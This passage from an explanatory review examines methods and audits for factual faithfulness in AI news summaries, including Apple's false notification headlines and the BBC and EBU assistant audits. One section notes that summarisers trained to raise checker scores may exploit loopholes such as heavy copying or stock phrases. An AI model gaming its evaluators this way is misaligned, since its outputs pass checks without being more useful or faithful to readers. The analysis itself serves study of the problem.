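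The gain also appears with both unused checkers, but they aren't fully independent evidence. AlignScore averages the best match for each part of the summary, much as SBERTScore does. FactCC works differently, but its scores barely correlated with human judgements on XSum in the FRANK study.

Choi and colleagues roughly tested AlignScore against human judgement on 100 pairs of TL;DR summaries. In each pair, one summary scored above 0.5 and the other did not. People chose the higher-scoring summary in 69 of the pairs. At that level of agreement, some of BART's 25-point rise is probably real, but DeepSeek's 0.7-point change could easily be noise.

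In a different but still automatic check, ChatGPT classified the errors in the summaries. Wrong nouns, predicates and quantities mostly became less frequent, and more summaries had no errors.

The evidence for using two checkers is stronger than the evidence for the filter. When only one checker supplied the labels, 13 of 32 training runs ended with a lower AlignScore than the original network. With both, all 16 runs ended higher, even without the filter. Adding the filter raised the score in 11 runs and lowered it in five.

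The labels also mattered. Choi and colleagues' own method, MPO, uses no checkers and assumes that the beam-search summary is always better. When Ye and colleagues trained BART on XSum with pairs of beam-search and greedy-search summaries, it reached an AlignScore of 36.3 with MPO's labels and 86.1 with the checkers' labels. But MPO was meant for pairs in which the rejected summary is a random sample. With those pairs, the scores were 66.4 and 72.0, so the 2026 paper's main comparison, which leaves them out, exaggerates the new method's lead.

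### What the summaries lost

ChatGPT compared summaries from the trained and original networks on 500 articles from each dataset. The trained network won fewer than half of the comparisons in seven of the eight tests, and five of those results are too low to attribute to chance. The instructions told ChatGPT to penalise irrelevant details and, if neither summary was good, to choose the more faithful one, so they weren't biased against faithful summaries.

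In its explanations, ChatGPT most often mentioned that the original network's summary had more detail. Ye and colleagues accept that their networks drop details to reduce the risk of error. For the match report, such a network might write "Northfield beat Easton" instead of "Ruiz scored twice as Northfield beat Easton 3-1". The shorter version is faithful, but a reader who wants the score has to open the article.

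The paper does not report how long the summaries were or how much they copied from the article. Copying is a serious possibility because a sentence taken from the article scores well on both training checkers and on AlignScore, a problem Maynez and colleagues warned about in 2020. Choi and colleagues measured copying over three rounds of their training and found that the summaries became more faithful but also copied more. One third-round summary was close to the title of the post.

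The checkers may have other loopholes. Ramprasad looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring summaries, and built a test around the phrase "the document discusses". A summariser trained to raise its scores could find such phrases by itself.

A fair test would compare the trained BART with an ordinary BART that copies equally often, as Ladhak and colleagues did for loss truncation. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from better paraphrasing rather than more copying.

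### Training against the wrong name

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FRSUM*, had already trained summarisers to avoid specific wrong names and numbers. The researchers took these from elsewhere in the article, so they didn't need a checker to label them.

They first measured how susceptible a network is to such alternatives. They gave it the words before each name or number in a reference summary, then compared the probability of the right continuation with that of every other name or number in the article. On XSum, a wrong one had a higher probability at some point in 26.7% of cases for BART and 37.3% for T5. For numbers alone, T5's rate was 43.4%.

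FRSUM adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

penalty = max(0, log P(wrong) − log P(right) + margin)

Suppose the reference summary is "Northfield won as Ana Ruiz scored twice". After "Northfield won as", the network gives "Ana Ruiz" a probability of 0.5 and "Marta Lind" 0.3. With a margin of 1, the penalty is ln(0.3 / 0.5) + 1, or 0.49. It falls to zero once Ruiz is about 2.7 times as likely as Lind. The method applies the penalty at each token of the name, using the most probable wrong alternative. During training, it also shifts the network's representation of the article in the direction that makes the right name less likely, so the network has to learn to predict the name despite the shift.

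Two annotators then counted errors by FRANK's types in 100 T5 summaries from each dataset. The table gives their averages.

| Error type | XSum: T5 | XSum: with FRSUM | CNN/DailyMail: T5 | CNN/DailyMail: with FRSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 24.5 | 20.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| Circumstance | 27.0 | 22.5 | 14.5 | 8.0 |
| Out-of-article | 35.0 | 35.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| All types | 103.5 | 92.5 | 30.0 | 17.5 |

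The training targeted entity and circumstance errors. Together, these fell by 49.1% on CNN/DailyMail but by much less on XSum. The paper gives the XSum reduction as 18.4% in its results and 17.5% in its introduction, while its printed totals of 51.5 and 41.0 imply 20.4%.

The method didn't reduce out-of-article errors on either dataset. It trains a network to choose correctly among names in the article, so it has little effect on invented ones. On XSum, the network was also still learning from reference summaries that contain invented details.

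The annotators saw no loss of informativeness. They ranked FRSUM's summaries first more often than ordinary T5's, by 34% to 30% on XSum and 42.5% to 40% on CNN/DailyMail. The samples are small, but they provide direct human evidence, which the 2026 experiment lacks.

The targeted errors on CNN/DailyMail fell by half, but T5's SummaC score rose only from 74.76 to 74.82 and its FactCC score from 75.3 to 76.4. The human count covered 100 summaries and may overstate the improvement. But if it is right, SummaC scores barely change when FRSUM removes name and number errors, and a form of SummaC supplied half the votes in the 2026 training.

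### Correcting a finished summary

A publisher that uses another company's model can't retrain it but can change the prompt. In *NTS-CoT*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2026) have a model list the event, the people and organisations involved, the place, the date and the result before it summarises an article. In a preliminary check, volunteers found unfaithful content in 28.6% of 1,500 summaries written without this step. Evaluators later judged the new system's timelines more faithful than a rival's in 68% of cases, but the systems also differed in how they chose dates and combined articles.

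Another option is to correct the summary afterwards. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval*, did this by replacing names:

1. For each summary sentence, the program finds the two article sentences with the most similar wording.
2. A BERT network estimates how likely each name in the summary is to be wrong.
3. If the estimate is above 0.5, the network scores the names in the retrieved sentences as replacements.
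4. The program inserts the highest-scoring name, provided that its score is also above 0.5.

In the paper's opening example, the singer David Crosby hit a jogger with his car, but the summary named the driver as Don Clotworthy, the police spokesman. Replacing Clotworthy's name with Crosby's is enough to correct the summary.

The program handled 91% of a test set correctly when half of the summaries had a planted error and the rest had none. On FactCC's test set of real machine summaries, it repaired only 7 of 62 faulty ones and spoiled 2 of 441 good ones. A BART network that rewrote the whole summary repaired 9 but spoiled 7. Some errors can't be fixed by swapping in another name. In one summary, a man had shot himself "on Raymond", where the article had "on the front porch". The program flagged "Raymond" as an error but had no suitable replacement, since a porch isn't a named entity.

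### Evidence from outside the article

Later systems also search the web. Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025), in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, tested two of them on 819 news summaries, many with deliberately altered words. In these systems, a language model writes questions about the summary, answers them from search results and uses the answers to revise the summary. The better system, RARR, scored 60 out of 100 for factuality with excerpts from Bing, 62 with only the model's own memory and 67 with the original article.

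Searching can also change what a summary is about. One article reported the arrest of the founder of Ozy Media on fraud charges. The other system, CoVe, added his name, the company's closure and the departure of its chairman in its correction. The correction also reported the arrest and then stated that there was no news of it.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, published in August 2026, presents a system called MECV. It splits a summary into claims and collects evidence on each from Wikipedia, a web search and the first 2,000 characters of the article. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat each rate how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average is above 0.5, a third model rewrites the claim. Ratings of 0.9 and 0 would average 0.45, so the claim would stand even though one model rated the evidence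 as strongly contradicting it.

MECV raised the factuality score of 100 summaries from 81 to 82. The 57 faulty ones went from 67 to 69, so most of their errors evidently remained. The paper also reports a 22-point lead over RARR with Bing, but it took RARR's score of 60 from Vladika and colleagues, who had used a different set of summaries. MECV's summaries already scored 21 points higher than that before any editing. When Llama replaced the model that extracts and rewrites claims, the system made no edits.

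In a separate sample of 50, three people rated MECV's summaries more reliable than the originals, by an average of 4.08 to 3.72 on a five-point scale. This gap is hard to reconcile with how rarely the system edits. If it had changed a tenth of the summaries, those would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points each, out of a possible four.

Outside sources, even when used well, can show that a statement is true but not that a summary is faithful to its article. In summary (e), Wikipedia might confirm that Northfield are the league champions. MECV would then have no reason to remove the remark, although the match report doesn't contain it. The invented semi-final in (d) might also survive if no source mentioned the occasion, because MECV looks for contradictions rather than missing support.

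A summary can be faithful to an article that is itself wrong. Suppose the match report gives the crowd as 12,400 but the club's website gives 12,900. A summary with 12,400 is faithful, and a system that relies on the website would change it to a figure the article doesn't contain. An editor would want to know about the discrepancy, but the correction belongs in the article.

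## Apple's news notification summaries

Apple's notification summaries put false statements on readers' phones under the names of news organisations. The feature combines several alerts from an app into one short message on the lock screen. Between November 2024 and January 2025, its summaries reported an arrest, a self-inflicted shooting and a darts title, none of which had happened. Apple switched the feature off for news in January 2025, then brought it back later that year with a warning.

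### Five weeks from complaint to suspension

The feature appeared in October 2024 with iOS 18.1, according to SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*. It worked only on recent iPhones and some iPads and Macs. On 21 November, a summary of three New York Times alerts began "Netanyahu arrested", and a journalist at the investigative website ProPublica posted a screenshot of it.

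Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature* reports that Apple began releasing its AI features in the UK on 11 December. Within days, a summary of BBC News alerts said that Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment publicly. By 19 December, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) had called on Apple to remove the feature.

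Two more errors followed on Friday 3 January 2025. One summary declared the darts player Luke Littler world champion before he had played the final, and another said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple first responded formally to the BBC's concerns the following Monday. It promised an update "in the coming weeks" that would make clearer when its software had written the text.

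Next, a summary of Washington Post alerts began "Pete Hegseth fired", then reported that Trump's tariffs were affecting inflation and that Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio had won confirmation. All of it was false, according to Straight Arrow's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*. On 16 January, Apple released a test version of iOS 18.3 that disabled summaries for all news and entertainment apps and put summaries for other apps in italics.

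### What the alerts had reported

| Summary | What the outlet had reported | Error type in FRANK's terms |
|---|---|---|
| "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | Mangione, a suspect in a shooting, had an angry outburst outside court | predicate or entity |
| "Netanyahu arrested" | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest | predicate |
| "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | Littler had won his semi-final | entity or circumstance |
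| "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player, was having an influence on his sport | entity |

The Mangione error is the easiest to trace, because the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* prints its own alert above the false summary. The alert calls him "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione" and says that he had an outburst as he fought extradition to New York. It uses "shooting" to describe the crime, but the summary said that Mangione had shot himself. This is a predicate error if the summary was meant to report the outburst, and an entity error if it was meant to report the original crime. The summary was probably based on this alert, though other alerts about Mangione may also have been waiting on the same phone.

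The summary "Netanyahu arrested" presents an order for his arrest as an arrest that had already happened. The evidence for this case is a little weaker, since the BBC could not verify the screenshot and the New York Times declined to comment.

The Littler summary leaves out a real semi-final, unlike summary (d), which invents one. The statement that Littler was champion became true when he won the final that evening, but it was still unfaithful because the BBC had not reported it. In another summary that day, Apple correctly told some BBC Sport readers that Littler would face Michael van Gerwen in the final.

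That correct statement appeared in the same notification as the false one about Nadal, who is Spanish. "Brazilian" fits Reis da Silva, so the summary seems to have kept his description but replaced his name with Nadal's. If a different alert on the phone mentioned Nadal, the error is intrinsic; otherwise, the name probably came from the model's training. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* says only that the summary "appeared to relate" to the story about Reis da Silva.

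A search for names missing from the source, like Nan and colleagues', would have caught none of the first three errors.

### Causes, known and inferred

Apple told the BBC that the feature was a beta, or unfinished, version that it was improving, but did not explain the errors. The software collects the alerts a user has missed and rewrites them as one message. The developer Simon Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, wrote that he understood the summaries to come from Apple's own three-billion-parameter model, running on the phone.

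Heavy compression is a likely cause. The BBC's alert about Mangione has 19 words, and the summary reduced it to four. The whole summary, which also covered Syria and South Korea, has 19 words as well, excluding the app's name. Alerts are also harder to shorten safely than articles because they have little repetition. An article about a semi-final will usually mention the stage of the tournament several times, while an alert may mention it once, and leaving it out can make the winner of the semi-final appear to be the champion.

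But lack of space did not force the error. "Luigi Mangione fights extradition" also has four words, and it is faithful to the alert.

Combining several stories could also let details move from one to another, but the four cases show little sign of this. The Mangione, Netanyahu and Littler errors could each have come from a single alert, and the BBC found the other items in its Mangione and Littler notifications accurate. Only the Nadal summary looks like a mixture of stories, and its wrong name may have come from the model's training instead.

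A model small enough to run on a phone may also make more mistakes, as small models generally did in FaithBench. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same alerts to a larger model, and by giving them to Apple's model one at a time.

The published cases cannot show how common the errors were, because people shared those summaries for being wrong. The BBC reported that Apple had not said how many complaints it had received. Each phone also has its own combination of alerts, so most summaries are probably unique, and outlets can't see the ones their readers saw. Even a very low error rate could matter across many phones. If a million phones each showed ten summarised headlines a day and one in 10,000 was false, readers would see 1,000 false headlines a day.

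### Label it, fix it or withdraw it

Apple said in January that the summaries were optional, that users could report problems, and that clearer labels would help. Until then, only a small icon of an arrow and two lines of text marked the summaries, which heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* described as surprisingly little.

A better label identifying who wrote the summaries would have dealt with part of the BBC's complaint. The false statements looked as though they came from the BBC's own app, and the broadcaster said that audiences had to be able to trust anything published in its name. But readers still could not have told from a label whether a summary was true. The BBC also wanted Apple to fix the errors, saying that some summaries "completely contradict" its reporting. It welcomed the suspension.

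The BBC had reason to worry that readers would blame it for errors in Apple's summaries. In a survey it published later in 2025, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

RSF wanted the feature removed rather than labelled. Vincent Berthier, the head of its technology and journalism desk, said that a label "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to check the news for themselves. Lock-screen summaries are meant to save people from opening each alert, so a reader who checks every summary gains nothing from them.

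MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024) also quotes Berthier's argument that AIs are "probability machines". This argument is weaker than his other one, because choosing words by probability means that nobody can guarantee a true summary, but not that false ones will appear at any particular rate.

After the suspension, RSF said Apple should not bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. No known summariser meets that standard, so the condition would in effect ban summaries that no person has checked. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told the BBC that, apart from human oversight, companies had no systematic way to guarantee that a model would never hallucinate.

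Willison also concluded that headline summaries need human review, which is hard to arrange when the phone generates a different summary for each user just before displaying it. News organisations could instead write a very short version of each alert for the phone to display unchanged. The phone could then no longer merge several stories into one sentence, but that matters little when the stories are unrelated.

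### Back with a red warning

Apple restored the feature for news apps in July 2025, in the fourth beta of iOS 26, and it remained in the final release, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*. Users can turn summaries on or off separately for news and entertainment apps, messaging and social apps, and all other apps. Only the news option has a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* says the warning "doesn't bode well" for a feature that relies on accuracy.

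The set-up screen includes a warning that the feature "will occasionally make mistakes" that could misrepresent the original notification, according to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*. The summaries appear in italics with a special symbol, and users can still report errors.

These changes make it much clearer than in 2024 who wrote the text, but they leave readers to check it, which was RSF's objection. The warnings do not define "occasionally," so users who turn the feature on cannot know whether the summaries have become more accurate.

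### Two audits of AI assistants

During the dispute with Apple, the BBC was also testing the AI assistants ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It published the results in February 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then repeated the tests with 22 organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages, and published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) in October.

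Both audits tested answers to questions about the news, not summaries of a supplied article. In the first, the BBC gave the assistants access to its website and told them to use BBC articles where possible, and its journalists reviewed the answers. Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* describes the assistants as summarising 100 BBC stories, which differs from the BBC's own account.

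For the second audit, the organisations asked the free version of each assistant 30 common questions, mostly in their own languages, and told it to use their reporting where possible. Journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions.

| | BBC audit (answers from December 2024) | EBU audit (answers from May and June 2025) |
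|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 362 | 2,709 |
| Significant problem of any kind | 51% | 45% |
| Factual errors | 19% of answers citing BBC content | 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems, including in quotations |
| Altered or invented quotations | 13% of quotations from BBC articles | 12% of answers with direct quotations had significant problems with them |

The BBC column counts quotations, while the EBU column counts answers, so an answer with three bad quotations counts only once in the EBU column. Only 1,053 of the EBU's answers contained a direct quotation, and 12% of those is about 5% of all its answers.

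The error rate depends on the definition used, even for the same set of answers. When the EBU compared the BBC's first-round answers with the later ones, it put significant accuracy problems in the first round at 31%, not 19%. By that measure, the BBC's share fell to 25% in the second round, based on 237 answers, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. The fall in significant problems of all kinds, from 51% to 37%, is too large to be due to chance, but the assistants' versions and the questions had both changed. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones.

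Some of the errors resemble those in summaries. ChatGPT attributed a quotation about Ukraine's minerals deal to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the speaker in the article it cited was the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to goods including "fentanyl-related items". In the White House document it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

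A quotation can also be wrong even when its meaning is unchanged. A union leader complained of "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000 with "no mitigation", but Perplexity quoted her as complaining of "drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000 "without any compensation". This would pass most faithfulness checks as a paraphrase, but it is false as a quotation because she did not use those words. A checker that compares only meaning would miss the error, but a search for the quoted words would find it.

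Other errors do not occur in ordinary summarisation. When journalists asked who the pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer, more than a month after his death. Copilot also gave the date of his death. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A faithful summary of that article could say the same, but Copilot wrongly used it as current news.

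The audits therefore measure the whole process, from finding a source to reporting it, so a 20% rate of accuracy problems can't be compared with a hallucination rate from Vectara. Sourcing was the most common problem in the EBU's results, with significant problems in 31% of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for each of the other assistants, but the rate of significant accuracy problems was between 18% and 22% for all four.

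The reviewers were experts in the news they were judging, which is a strength. They also worked for organisations that worry about losing readers to AI assistants, and the EBU used the report to call for regulation. These interests don't invalidate the errors the report documents, many of which anyone can check against the cited source, but the reviewers had to judge whether a response had "some" problems or "significant" ones. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The assistants have changed several times since those tests.

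### A wrong summary of a car crash

An experiment published in September 2026 suggests how much an error can matter once someone has read it. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested whether a misleading summary changes people's memory of an event they have watched, in this case an animated collision between a car and a pedestrian rather than a news story.

Researchers first had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise two versions of a 25-second video in which a car hits a pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention the collision and 12 added things that weren't in the video. The researchers had asked for at least 300 words on this short, simple scene, which may have encouraged padding but hardly explains why the collision was missing.

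The memory experiment had three steps:

1. Participants watched one version of the video, in which the car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign.
2. After 24 to 48 hours, they read a summary that matched the video or one that named the wrong sign.
3. They took a test of 12 questions with two possible answers each. The critical question asked which sign they had seen.

Among the 328 people left after attention checks, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Participants still remembered other things well, and 96.6% correctly said whether the scene took place by day or night.

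The researchers made the misleading summaries by taking AI-written ones and replacing the details that differed between the two videos, so that each contained a chosen, plausible error. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an error, but not how often AI summaries mislead people or what an omission such as the missing collision would do.

Damage to memory may not explain the whole gap of almost 39 points. The accurate summaries presumably named the right sign, which would have helped people who had forgotten it or never noticed it. Such people in the other group would have relied on the wrong information. Some participants may also have remembered the sign correctly but trusted the summary over their own memory. The score of 44.8% does not settle the matter, because with groups of about equal size it is statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

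The difference between a distorted memory and a mistaken belief may not matter much for people who read Apple's summaries. Someone who sees "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" on a lock screen has usually not read the story, so they have no earlier memory to contradict it. A test closer to Apple's case would have people read a faulty summary, either alone or after the news article.

Telling participants that AI had written the summary did not change the effect, and neither did how much they trusted AI, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026). This counts against relying on labels such as italics and an icon to protect readers. Apple's red warning states more explicitly that the meaning may have changed, but it appears when a user turns the feature on, perhaps months before a false headline arrives.
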